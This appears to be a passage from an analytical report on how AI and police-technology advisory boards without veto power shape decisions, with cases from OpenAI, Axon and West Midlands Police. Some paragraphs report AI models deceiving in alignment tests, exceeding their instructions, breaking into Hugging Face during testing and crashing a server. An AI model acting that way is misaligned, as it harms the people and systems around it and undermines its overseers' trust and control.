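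The testimony also shows that an oversight body can intervene without the public knowing. The committee had intervened at least twice, but none of its interventions were publicly known before May 2026, so an observer might have concluded that its veto had no practical effect. Its record became public only because Musk sued. The Safety Advisory Group may also have had an effect that isn't publicly known, but there is no reason to assume that this is true of every body without a public record of interventions.

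OpenAI's clearest decision against a release came in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done badly in alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but argued that a private company should not control such decisions.

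The public explanation for the cancellation came from an employee, who cited internal tests. The committee or the advisory group may have pressed for it, but the simpler explanation is that the test results persuaded the company's leaders. If so, the case shows that a developer can stop a release on safety grounds without an outside order, but not that an adviser changed the decision.

A veto over releases also does little about harm that occurs before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was not required. After AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have intervened if it had known.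 It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

### The well-being council and the plan for adult mode

OpenAI introduced its well-being council on 14 October 2025. Its members study subjects such as mental health, child development and how people use computers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. The company added that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

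Some members had already advised OpenAI informally on parental controls for ChatGPT. OpenAI says they helped it decide which controls to build first, how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and what tone those messages should take. OpenAI had already decided to build the controls, so this advice was easy to accept, much like AISI's advice on improving a filter.

A few hours after the council's launch, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The plan, which became known as adult mode, followed the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". That principle is defensible, since adults can legally read and write erotica elsewhere. Altman also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic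 mode*.

The announcement surprised Altman's own employees. The council had held its first meeting the week before, and there is no public sign that anyone asked its members about the plan. OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, three months after it had publicly committed to the plan. The council therefore lacked the advantage of early involvement that committees have when they examine draft bills.

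All eight members of OpenAI's well-being council opposed the plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use them. One member mentioned users who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council it would go ahead anyway.

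### An age check that missed one minor in eight

The council's second objection depended on how well OpenAI could recognise minors. The company planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of requiring identity documents from everyone. At one point this system took about 12 per cent of minors for adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million minors

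Twelve million minors could have passed the check. Many of them would never have asked for erotica, but if even one in twenty had tried, 600,000 would have got through. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) gives a slightly lower error rate of about 10 per cent, which would still have let 10 million pass. To bring that number below one million, OpenAI would have needed an error rate of less than 1 per cent.

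OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both claims may be true, but an industry standard for showing suitable advertisements, for instance, might be far too weak for this purpose. OpenAI could have made the check stricter, but it would then have treated more adults as minors and asked them to prove their age, making the product less attractive to the adults it was for.

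### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date. It said it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, and acknowledged internal concerns and technical problems. At that stage it still insisted that adult mode was coming.

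On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

The plan has apparently not been revived. On 6 September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, launched in August, with tighter limits on sexual content. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in October the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that the teen version's protections did not work as promised. This finding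 somewhat supports the council's doubts that OpenAI could keep minors away from adult content.

OpenAI had several reasons to give up adult mode in March, and the council's objection was only one of them:

| Possible cause | Evidence that it mattered | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The council | OpenAI's planned research covers emotional attachment, one of the council's main concerns | OpenAI heard the objection in January and decided to go ahead |
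| Employees | Some questioned whether the feature served the company's mission | Others had continued to work on it for months |
| Investors | Some saw a risk to OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside" | The evidence comes from unnamed sources |
| Lawsuits | At least eight blamed ChatGPT for contributing to deaths, and OpenAI had just listed them among its top business risks | OpenAI already faced a suit of this kind in 2025, while it was planning the feature |
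| Business focus | OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, in the same week | This explains a postponement better than a need for long-term research |
| Technical faults | The age check missed many minors, and the models were hard to train | Engineers might have fixed both with more time |

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and now had to train them to produce some kinds but not others. When engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Unlike a faulty age check, which might have exposed minors to legal erotica, this problem would also affect what adults saw.

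Investor criticism and resistance inside the company were decisive, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*. This is plausible because investors could affect OpenAI's ability to raise money and employees had to build the feature, while the council had neither kind of leverage. But the causes reinforced one another. Investors would have had less reason to worry about the company's reputation if the age check had worked, and the lawsuits made warnings about emotional dependence riskier to ignore.

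### What the council and the leak changed

Without the council, OpenAI would still have had the lawsuits, the unreliable age check, models that produced scenes it could not lawfully offer, and investors who saw little to gain. These problems would probably have been enough to stop adult mode, or at least to delay it past the spring. The council's private advice therefore probably made little difference to whether OpenAI launched the feature.

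The council may have had more influence on the reason OpenAI gave for dropping the plan. OpenAI cited the need for long-term research into emotional attachment, which was the first thing the council warned about. If OpenAI had dropped the plan only because of investors, or because its age check was poor, it would have no obvious need for that research. But OpenAI's employees had also raised concerns about compulsive use and about chatbots displacing real relationships, so the idea could have come from them.

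The leak probably mattered more than the meeting in January. The Wall Street Journal published the council's objections between the postponement in early March and the Financial Times report on 25 March, so the leak did not cause the postponement unless OpenAI's executives already knew the story was coming. But the company had previously insisted it would go ahead with the plan, and it abandoned the plan within about three weeks of the story.

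The three-week interval is suggestive, but other pressures were growing at the same time. The leak allowed employees and investors who already disliked the plan to cite eight experts whom OpenAI itself had chosen. It also increased OpenAI's legal risk. If a user had died after becoming attached to the erotic chatbot, the family's lawyers could have cited a published warning about that danger. They might have obtained the council's advice during a lawsuit anyway, but after the leak they would know to look for it. Most likely, the leak somewhat hastened a decision that OpenAI was already approaching and made it somewhat harder to reverse.

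Without the leak, the public record would have shown only that OpenAI appointed a well-being council, postponed a risky product and then decided to do more research. Outsiders might have cited the council as an example of a successful advisory body. The leak revealed that OpenAI had first overruled its advisers and changed its mind two months later, when ignoring the same advice had more serious consequences.

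An adviser cannot rely on leaks. The council had no stated right to publish its views, and its members had no obvious way to put pressure on the company except by resigning. Leaks can also damage the council's relationship with the company, because executives who expect its comments to reach a newspaper may show it less, or show it plans only once they are final. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this, but the council already had little access to ideas early on.

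Unlike the council, the Safety and Security Committee could have halted the release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee's concerns included the effects of AI models on people's mental health. OpenAI had also promised the attorneys general that it would keep working to reduce risks to teenagers. A product that might make users emotionally dependent and reach millions of minors seems to fall well within the committee's responsibilities.

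It is unknown whether the committee considered adult mode. Kolter testified about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved it, so one of the two formal delays could have concerned it. That is unlikely, because Kolter spoke of delaying models, and adult mode was a feature of ChatGPT. OpenAI's announcement of the council mentions regular meetings with the company's teams, but no right to raise objections with the committee. With such a right, the council could have taken its January warning to people with the authority to stop the launch.

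## Ethics boards for police AI: Axon and West Midlands Police

OpenAI's well-being council unanimously objected to adult mode, but outsiders learned of this only through a leak. Two ethics boards for police technology have a much fuller public record. One advised Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and body cameras, and the other advises West Midlands Police, an English force that builds its own predictive software. Both boards published advice about particular products, so anyone can compare it with what happened next.

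### Axon's board and face matching

Axon created its board in 2018 to guide its work on AI, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members, who then suggested and ratified others. By 2019 the board had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and former police chiefs. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings.

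Axon's ethics board had good terms for an advisory body. Axon promised to consult it before launching any product that raised ethical concerns. Members had to keep unfinished products confidential but could speak freely about public ones. The board wrote that Axon had never refused it information.

The board's first major subject was face matching, which identifies people by comparing their faces with those in a database. It considered three uses on body cameras: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people, and spotting people on a "most wanted" list. In June 2019 it concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify using it. Claims of 99 per cent accuracy meant little when the camera was moving or the light was poor, and the software performed worse on women, young people and people of colour. The board left open whether better technology could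 make such use acceptable.

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that the company would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. The board had gone further, recommending that Axon stop developing face matching products altogether, including for its online evidence store. *Axon AI Ethics Board*, by the Policing Project, the New York University centre that staffed the board, describes a broader promise not to develop such products, "given the current state of the technology".

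The promise required little immediate change at Axon, which had told the board that no staff were working on adding face matching to a product, although it was following the research. The advice therefore did not stop an existing project, though it may have kept one from starting. The board also believed that its private discussions had changed which products Axon developed, but outsiders cannot check this because the board had agreed not to discuss unreleased products publicly.

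### The Edmonton trial

According to the digital rights group EFF, Axon continued to research face recognition after 2019. On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon's body cameras. Up to 50 officers took part, and no other force had tested these cameras, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The police had flagged 6,341 people and also wanted to find suspects with outstanding warrants for serious crimes, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. This is close to the "most wanted" list the board had discussed.

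The trial did not clearly break Axon's promise. Smith called it "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, and Smith's 2019 promise ruled out only sales of the technology, and only for the time being. The board's objection was also conditional. It wanted far greater accuracy, equal performance across groups, evidence of real benefits, and a public decision in each place that adopted the technology. If Edmonton had met those conditions, the trial would have been consistent with the board's advice.

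Face recognition may well have improved enough in six years to meet the first two conditions, but the public process fell short. The police lacked approval from Alberta's privacy commissioner, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Barry Friedman, a former chair of Axon's board, told the Associated Press that there had been too little public debate, testing and expert vetting. Axon could have measured accuracy on volunteers before it pointed the cameras at passers-by, though Smith could reasonably answer that a trial is how a company finds out whether a product is useful.

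Even a low error rate can matter in a busy city. Suppose that 50 officers each film 200 faces a day and that the software wrongly matches one face in a thousand:

50 × 200 × 0.001 = 10 false matches a day

If the cameras also correctly recognised two wanted people that day, ten of the twelve matches would still be wrong. The board had warned in 2019 that false matches to a "most wanted" list could prime officers for a bad encounter with an innocent person.

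The police planned to end the trial in December, but Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described it as under way in April. The 2019 advice therefore seems to have affected the timing of Axon's decision more than its content. It probably didn't cause the whole delay of more than six years, since Axon had no product close to launch in 2019 and camera batteries could not support continuous face scanning. The advice did let critics later judge Axon against what its own experts had said. One critic quoted by Biometric Update called it "baffling and risky" to test what those experts had warned against.

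### The Taser drone and the resignations

In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a narrow pilot of a Taser-armed drone, according to the members' statement quoted by AI News. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to place armed drones in schools and other likely targets, surrounded by cameras that could stream live video. If the Taser failed, the drone could ram the attacker, according to Fortune (2022).

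Friedman had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as quoted in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Other members also asked the company to hold back. Smith went ahead, and within a week nine of the board's twelve members had resigned. (A trade magazine gave the total as thirteen.)

Since only eight members had voted against the pilot, at least one of the nine who resigned must have supported it or joined the board after the vote. Those who resigned objected both to the drone and to how Axon had treated them. They had always known that their role was advisory, and they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before. This time the company had also "bypassed" its commitment to consult them, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022).

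Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. It said it had meant the announcement "to initiate a conversation", according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Days earlier, Smith had defended the plan and said the company was pressing ahead, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

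The resignations very probably contributed to the pause, because private advice had already failed twice. But many people outside the company also disliked the idea of armed drones in schools. EFF (2022) credited both public pressure and the board, although one of the nine who resigned was on its staff, so it may have given the board too much credit. Axon might have paused without the resignations, but it would have found it easier to wait for the criticism to pass.

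The resignations were more effective than those over aducanumab, which came after the FDA had approved the drug. Axon had only announced its drone, so it could pause the project without recalling drones or disappointing customers who already had them.

The nine members could not put pressure on Axon by resigning a second time. By September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup. The purchase does not mean Axon had revived the Taser drone, but the nine no longer had a right to see the company's plans. When the Edmonton trial began, Friedman could criticise it only from outside.

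### The West Midlands committee

Data scientists in West Midlands Police's Data Analytics Lab build models of crime. In 2019 the office of the Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, set up a committee to review the Lab's work. The commissioner's office appointed the chair, Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, and provides the committee's administrative staff. Members are volunteers with expertise in subjects such as data science, human rights and social exclusion, alongside representatives of the community, the police and the commissioner.

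The committee meets every three months. The Lab sends it papers and presents each project, sometimes with a police officer who can explain how the force would use it. Members then discuss the project in private and choose one of six verdicts:

- approve the project
- approve it with minor amendments
- approve it with major amendments
- reject it
- ask for more information
- for a policy already in operation, continue or change course

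These verdicts are only advice, and the chief constable decides what the force uses. The committee publishes most of its papers and minutes but leaves out sensitive material. Oswald (2022) points out in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* that the committee has no budget or legal powers, and cannot demand information, start an investigation or audit what the force does with its advice.

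Between April 2019 and September 2020 the committee reviewed 18 projects. Thirteen came from the Lab, four from a national police analytics project and one from the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

### A model to predict serious violence

One of the national project's proposals, Most Serious Violence, was a model to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. In March 2020 its developers told the committee that they were reconsidering the problem and the data and would report back, according to replies published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020).

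At one point the developers believed that 54 per cent of the model's predictions for the West Midlands were right. Committee members repeatedly told them that this was not good enough, because the police might visit people at home in response to a prediction. By July 2020 the best figure in the developers' submission was 38 per cent, which meant that at least 62 of every 100 people the model flagged as future offenders would have been wrongly flagged.

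The committee advised against going ahead. Besides the error rate, it was concerned that the proposal had too few safeguards against coercive action by the police. A coding error had also made the model look much better than it was. The national project shelved the model and returned to the committee in November 2021 with a dashboard on violent crime, according to minutes published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2022).

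The coding error makes it harder to judge the committee's influence, since competent developers might have dropped such a poor model anyway. But members had objected even when they thought the model was right 54 per cent of the time. A police interviewee in a later study said the committee's objections were part of the reason for shelving the model. This is good evidence of counterfactual influence because it comes from the police, who received the advice.

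Other proposals had different outcomes:

| Project | Committee's advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Community tension and violence | None needed | The Lab had already dropped it because the data could not support a prediction |
| Most Serious Violence | Do not proceed | The national project shelved it |
| Offender management | Concern about stop-and-search records | The Lab removed records of searches that had found nothing |
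| Knife crime locations | Provide more information | In use by December 2025 |

The knife crime model predicts which one-kilometre squares are likely to have injuries over the next four weeks. In July 2020 the committee unanimously asked how the Lab would check for bias and what police would do in the areas it identified, according to minutes published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020). Members worried that the model would lead to aggressive policing and stigmatise neighbourhoods, and suspected that officers already knew which areas were worst.

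In December 2025, West Midlands Police listed the model as one of four it was using and said the model informed patrol decisions. The force may have answered the committee's questions well by then, but the public cannot easily find out because no published record systematically shows whether the force followed the committee's advice on each project.

### Oswald's study

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) reports a six-month study of the committee's influence. The researchers interviewed ten committee members, six people from the Lab and the police, and ten community representatives not involved in the committee. They also analysed the committee's minutes and papers and examined two of the Lab's tools.

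Oswald led the study while chairing the committee, which is a conflict of interest. Other researchers did the interviews and analysis, according to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because interviewees knew Oswald chaired the committee. Their criticisms and the documents are therefore more convincing than their general praise.

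One police interviewee complained that finished Lab products were not in use because staff were waiting for permission, when the decision belonged to the chief constable. This is some of the best evidence that an advisory body can delay a deployment without a veto, because someone who resents the committee's influence has little reason to exaggerate it.

The committee also influenced projects before it saw them. A Lab interviewee described warning colleagues that staff were not prepared to defend certain proposals in front of the committee. This account of anticipated reaction is more specific than most of what ministers and officials told Russell and Benton about select committees, but it includes no example of a proposal that changed.

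The offender management model shows the committee's influence and its limits. The model estimates which offenders will go on to commit seriously harmful crimes within two years. The Lab removed the unsuccessful stop-and-search records because of the committee's concerns about bias, and a police interviewee said this did not make the model less accurate. But when the committee asked whether any of the data could reveal a person's ethnicity, the Lab ran a test that found no problem, so it changed nothing.

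The committee apparently missed a different weakness. Between September 2021 and April 2022 the model was right about 92 per cent of offenders, but only 38 per cent of those it identified as high risk went on to commit such crimes. Both figures can be true because few offenders become more dangerous. The Lab's published measures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 offenders:

| | Committed a seriously harmful crime | Did not |
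|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 41 | 66 |
| Model predicted that they would not | 14 | 880 |

(The numbers add up to 1,001 because of rounding.) The model was much better at identifying people who were unlikely to become dangerous than those who were likely to. The Lab reported that the 38 per cent figure was lower than in earlier tests, but Oswald and colleagues found no record that the committee had commented on it. Volunteers who meet four times a year can easily miss a change like that in a technical paper.

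The committee's influence can also fade as the force revisits a decision. The model originally excluded people whom police suspected of a crime but had not charged. In 2022 an internal evaluation recommended including data on suspects, and the Lab and the committee were still discussing this in June 2024. The model was not among the four that the force listed in December 2025, but that may have had nothing to do with the committee, since offender managers had made little use of the model.

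### Resignation and repeated review

Axon's board had its greatest visible effect when nine members, most of the board, resigned. The West Midlands committee has influence because it keeps reviewing the Lab's work, and a Lab that expects to return every few months has a reason to answer its questions. Repeated review suits the many small choices involved in designing a model, such as whether to include stop-and-search records. Resigning over one of those choices would be unlikely to make headlines. Resignation is more effective against a single bad decision that the public can understand.

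The committee publishes its minutes, so its members can also apply pressure without leaving. Axon's board could publish too, but its members had to keep products in development confidential, so they could not easily have warned the public about the drone before the company announced it.

Even with repeated review, the committee can review only what the force brings to it. Members complained that projects did not reliably come back for review once they were in use. Ordinary office software can also escape proper review. In September 2025 the commissioner's ethics panel asked whether the force would train officers to use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. A senior officer said there was already a policy on its use but that training everyone would be expensive, according to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper.

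A month later the authorities decided to ban supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The force's intelligence report for that decision mentioned an earlier match that never took place, an error that came from Copilot. Senior officers at first told MPs that they had not used AI. The panel had asked a sensible question before the ban, but it had no power to make the force train its staff.

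### Do advisory boards only lend legitimacy?

Critics argue that a company or police force can use an ethics board to make a project look responsible when it would have gone ahead anyway. About 40 civil rights groups raised a version of this objection when Axon's board began. In a letter reproduced in the board's 2019 report, they said a process that did not centre on people from heavily policed communities "will have no legitimacy". They also called live face recognition on body cameras unethical whatever the safeguards. Several civil rights advocates declined Axon's invitation to join the board.

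The Edmonton trial makes their position look stronger. The board's conditional advice let Axon present itself as responsible in 2019 and return to the technology later, whereas a permanent refusal would have been harder to reinterpret. But Axon would have been less likely to accept one, and without a board, critics would have had no public promise to cite.

Oswald acknowledges that the West Midlands committee gave "a certain level of validation" to projects that went ahead. The committee's supporters reply that the police dropped or redesigned others, and one committee member called the abandoned projects the best proof that the police listened. Not every abandoned project is evidence of this, since the Lab had given up on the community tension model before asking for advice. The Most Serious Violence project and the removal of the stop-and-search records are better examples. They show that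 the committee has done more than lend legitimacy, but not how often.

The committee probably lends the force little legitimacy among local people, because most of the community representatives in the study had never heard of it. It may be more useful to the force when journalists or researchers ask questions. In December 2025, the force responded to a request for documents about its predictive tools by directing the applicant to the committee's published papers. Those papers are useful, but without a record of what the force did with the advice, a reader could easily mistake the committee's review for approval. Oswald and colleagues recommended keeping such a record for every project and making it public where appropriate.

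## When persuasion does the work of authority

The data lab at West Midlands Police removed some stop-and-search records from a model because the force's ethics committee was worried about bias. Axon paused its armed drone as nine of its advisers publicly resigned. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. Nobody used a veto in these cases, but the decision-makers changed course for very different reasons.

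Advice from a body without a veto can work in four ways. It can give decision-makers new information, make refusal harder through publicity, lead them to change plans because they expect it, or come with the threat of an order if they ignore it.

### Information the decision-maker lacks

A tester who finds a fault has to be believed before the finding can change anything. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that belief depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. In their model, a sender who knows a fact sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender can exaggerate freely, and the receiver knows it. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will divide the possible facts into ranges and reveal only which range the truth lies in.

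Suppose a model needs between zero and ten weeks of repairs before launch, every length is equally likely, and only the tester knows the true figure. The developer wants to launch as soon as the repairs are done, but the tester is more cautious and wants to wait an extra week. If the developer believed exact figures from the tester, the tester would always add a week, so the developer can't believe them.

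The tester can still credibly call the fault "minor" or "serious" if the line between the two is at three weeks. A developer that hears "minor" waits 1.5 weeks, the middle of the range from zero to three, and one that hears "serious" waits 6.5. If the repairs take exactly three weeks, the tester would like a wait of four, which is 2.5 weeks away from either result, and so gains nothing by lying. More generally, if the tester wants b extra weeks, the line is at 5 − 2b weeks:

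| Extra weeks the tester wants | Repairs the tester calls "minor" | Developer's wait after "minor" | Developer's wait after "serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 3 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| 2 | Under 1 week | 0.5 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 2.5 or more | None | Does not arise | 5 weeks |

In the last row, the tester calls every fault serious, so the developer learns nothing and waits the five weeks it would have chosen without a tester. If the two disagreed by only half a week, the tester could use three grades instead of two.

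Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the subject explain that a sender and receiver with identical interests can be completely honest, while messages between people with directly opposed interests are worthless. Similarly, an adviser who wants a delay whatever the facts would always give the warning that produced the longest delay, and the developer would learn to ignore it.

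Evidence that the developer can check avoids much of this difficulty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with research, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A working jailbreak comes close to this second case. When AISI sends one to a developer, the developer's engineers can run it themselves, so it hardly matters whether AISI is more cautious than they are. OpenAI's well-being council had no comparable proof that erotic chats would make people emotionally dependent, because the product did not exist yet.

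Checkable evidence can also make silence informative. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) examines sellers who give buyers verifiable information to influence what they buy. Suppose five sellers have products of quality 1 to 5 and can prove it for free. Buyers at first assume a silent seller's product is average, a 3, so the sellers with a 4 and a 5 publish their proof. The average among the silent sellers then falls to 2, so the seller with a 3 has a reason to publish. The seller with a 2 then publishes for the same reason, and only the worst seller stays silent.

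This reasoning works only if buyers know that every seller has proof to show. An AI company that publishes no outside review may be hiding a bad one or may never have asked for one, and customers usually can't tell which.

Bringing in more advisers does not always help. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competing sources, while competition is generally not enough for one who lacks those advantages. OpenAI's engineers know their own filters and understand what AISI wants, so one good tester may be enough for them. The officials who heard about Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 were getting calls from several companies and had their own government testers, but they acted before anyone had established how serious the jailbreak was.

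### Publicity and the cost of refusal

Publicity works only if someone other than the adviser and the decision-maker hears the advice, cares about it and can penalize a company that ignores it. After the vote against aducanumab, insurers could refuse to pay for the drug. Parents who read about OpenAI's well-being council could at most cancel a subscription, but investors and the lawyers suing the company could do more.

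Findings published after a launch, as AISI's often are, come too late to affect it. But a public quarrel before the launch can make a company less willing to give way. A tester may therefore do best to raise a fault privately while the developer can still fix it, and to publish later. The developer is more likely to be persuaded if it believes the tester would publicize a refusal to fix the fault. AISI has some of this leverage, but CAISI lost most of its own when it stopped publishing its evaluations.

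A decision-maker that fears publicity may also stop asking for advice. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of existing research, interprets the figures from Daval and colleagues as a sign that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy but avoids calling them back before a controversial reversal. The figures are consistent with that motive but can't establish it, since officials may have thought new trial results made a second meeting unnecessary.

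### Anticipated reactions

The Harvard political scientist Carl Friedrich named the idea of anticipated reactions. In *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), he argued that most influence changes conduct "without any outward appearance of change", because people expect a reaction and adjust to it beforehand.

Friedrich's main example came from the British Foreign Office. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official, was once asked privately how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. He could think of only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked officials' daily work, in which they constantly discussed how the public and Parliament would react to each possible move. They rarely had to reverse a policy because they had usually guessed the reaction correctly.

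Friedrich turned this into a rule for finding hidden influence. If a person or group has visibly forced one reversal, they probably influence many other decisions in the same setting. The West Midlands committee fits the rule. It helped stop the serious violence model, and someone in the data lab warned colleagues about proposals they weren't ready to defend before the committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally requested two delays, so the company's staff probably prepare more carefully for its reviews than those two requests suggest.

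The rule gives no reason to assume influence where nobody has seen a reversal. Developers have repaired filters because of AISI's findings, so they probably also strengthen filters before AISI tests them. But no developer is known to have stopped a launch because of AISI, so the claim that developers drop dangerous launches for fear of what AISI might find is a guess.

Anticipation can also make decisions worse. Friedrich believed that fear of the Liberal public's reaction made the Foreign Secretary, Lord Grey, hesitate in 1914 to say that Britain would fight. He called this influence "of the most fatal sort". A developer that expects a hostile reviewer might similarly avoid the tests most likely to produce bad results.

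### The shadow of hierarchy

Companies may accept advice because they expect a law or an order if they refuse. Political scientists call this threat the shadow of hierarchy. Heritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements by two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. But once the companies had averted the legislation, they faced much weaker pressure to carry out their promises, and differences in market incentives explained why one industry performed better than the other.

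During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to help government testers. That help could run into the same difficulty, because Anthropic lost its most immediate reason to be generous when the government lifted the export controls. Anthropic may still keep every promise, especially since the government could impose controls again.

A credible threat doesn't always work. Meyer examined self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves goods by a combination of ships, trains and lorries. The industry found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, and public authorities had a good deal of control over the private negotiations. The threat still didn't produce the intended result, which Meyer called puzzling.

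Threats also make persuasion hard to recognise. Friedrich wrote that visible consent can hide force that matters greatly in a relationship, and pointed out that the victim of a hold-up also "consents". OpenAI's agreement to stage the release of GPT-5.6 was much more voluntary than the victim's, but its public consent is similarly poor evidence of what it would have done without the threat.

### A condition for holding back

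All four ways can be put into one simple condition. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer holds back a release when

s·p·H + R + q·S > B

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the chance of harm, as the developer estimates it
- H is the size of the harm
- s is the share of the harm that the developer would bear itself
- R is the damage to its reputation if it refuses the advice
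- q is the chance of a sanction, such as an order or a fine, and S is what the sanction would cost
- B is the gain from releasing now instead of waiting

Information changes p, publicity changes R, and the shadow of hierarchy changes q·S. Anticipated reaction needs no separate symbol, because it means the developer works out the left-hand side before the adviser speaks.

Suppose that B is 100, H is 2,000 and R is zero. A tester's report raises the developer's estimate of p from 0.02 to 0.06:

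| Situation | s·p·H | q·S | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears all the harm, before the report | 1 × 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 | 0 | 40 | Release |
| Developer bears all the harm, after the report | 1 × 0.06 × 2,000 = 120 | 0 | 120 | Hold |
| Developer bears a quarter, after the report | 0.25 × 0.06 × 2,000 = 30 | 0 | 30 | Release |
| Developer bears a quarter, after the report, with a possible sanction | 30 | 0.4 × 200 = 80 | 110 | Hold |
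| Developer bears a quarter, before the report, with a possible sanction | 0.25 × 0.02 × 2,000 = 10 | 80 | 90 | Release |

Given the same report, a developer stops the launch if it would bear all the harm but goes ahead if most of the harm would fall on other people. The developer in the third row may believe the whole report and still launch. Better testing would change its decision only if the testers found a much larger danger, with p above 0.2. Publicity could change it only if refusing cost the developer more than 70.

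In the last two rows, the developer faces the same possible sanction but holds back only after the report. Neither the report nor the threat would have been enough alone. A government that wants its testers to have influence can therefore use both good evidence and a credible threat, although the threat makes it harder to tell afterwards what the evidence contributed.

A report's effect also depends on whether the developer believes it. If the developer in the second row only half trusted the report and set p at 0.04, it would calculate a total of 80 and release the model. Sobel and Crawford's tester, who can only say "minor" or "serious", is likely to be doubted more often than a tester with a working jailbreak.

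The condition also helps explain why developers accept repairs more readily than delays. Suppose a new filter would cut the risk from 0.06 to 0.03. A developer that bears a quarter of the harm would save 0.25 × 0.03 × 2,000 = 15, so it should add the filter if that costs less than 15, even though it would refuse to give up 100 by waiting. British departments behaved in a roughly similar way. Elston and Zhang found that the departments carried out changes to internal management and guidance most fully and quickly, while requests for research and data progressed most slowly and were completed least often.

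Real developers don't know p or H with any precision, and their leaders may disagree about both. Some would refuse to cause a disaster even if all the harm fell on other people, which amounts to a higher s. The gain from releasing now depends partly on rivals, and a developer that expects a competitor to launch next week may think waiting protects nobody.

### The cases compared

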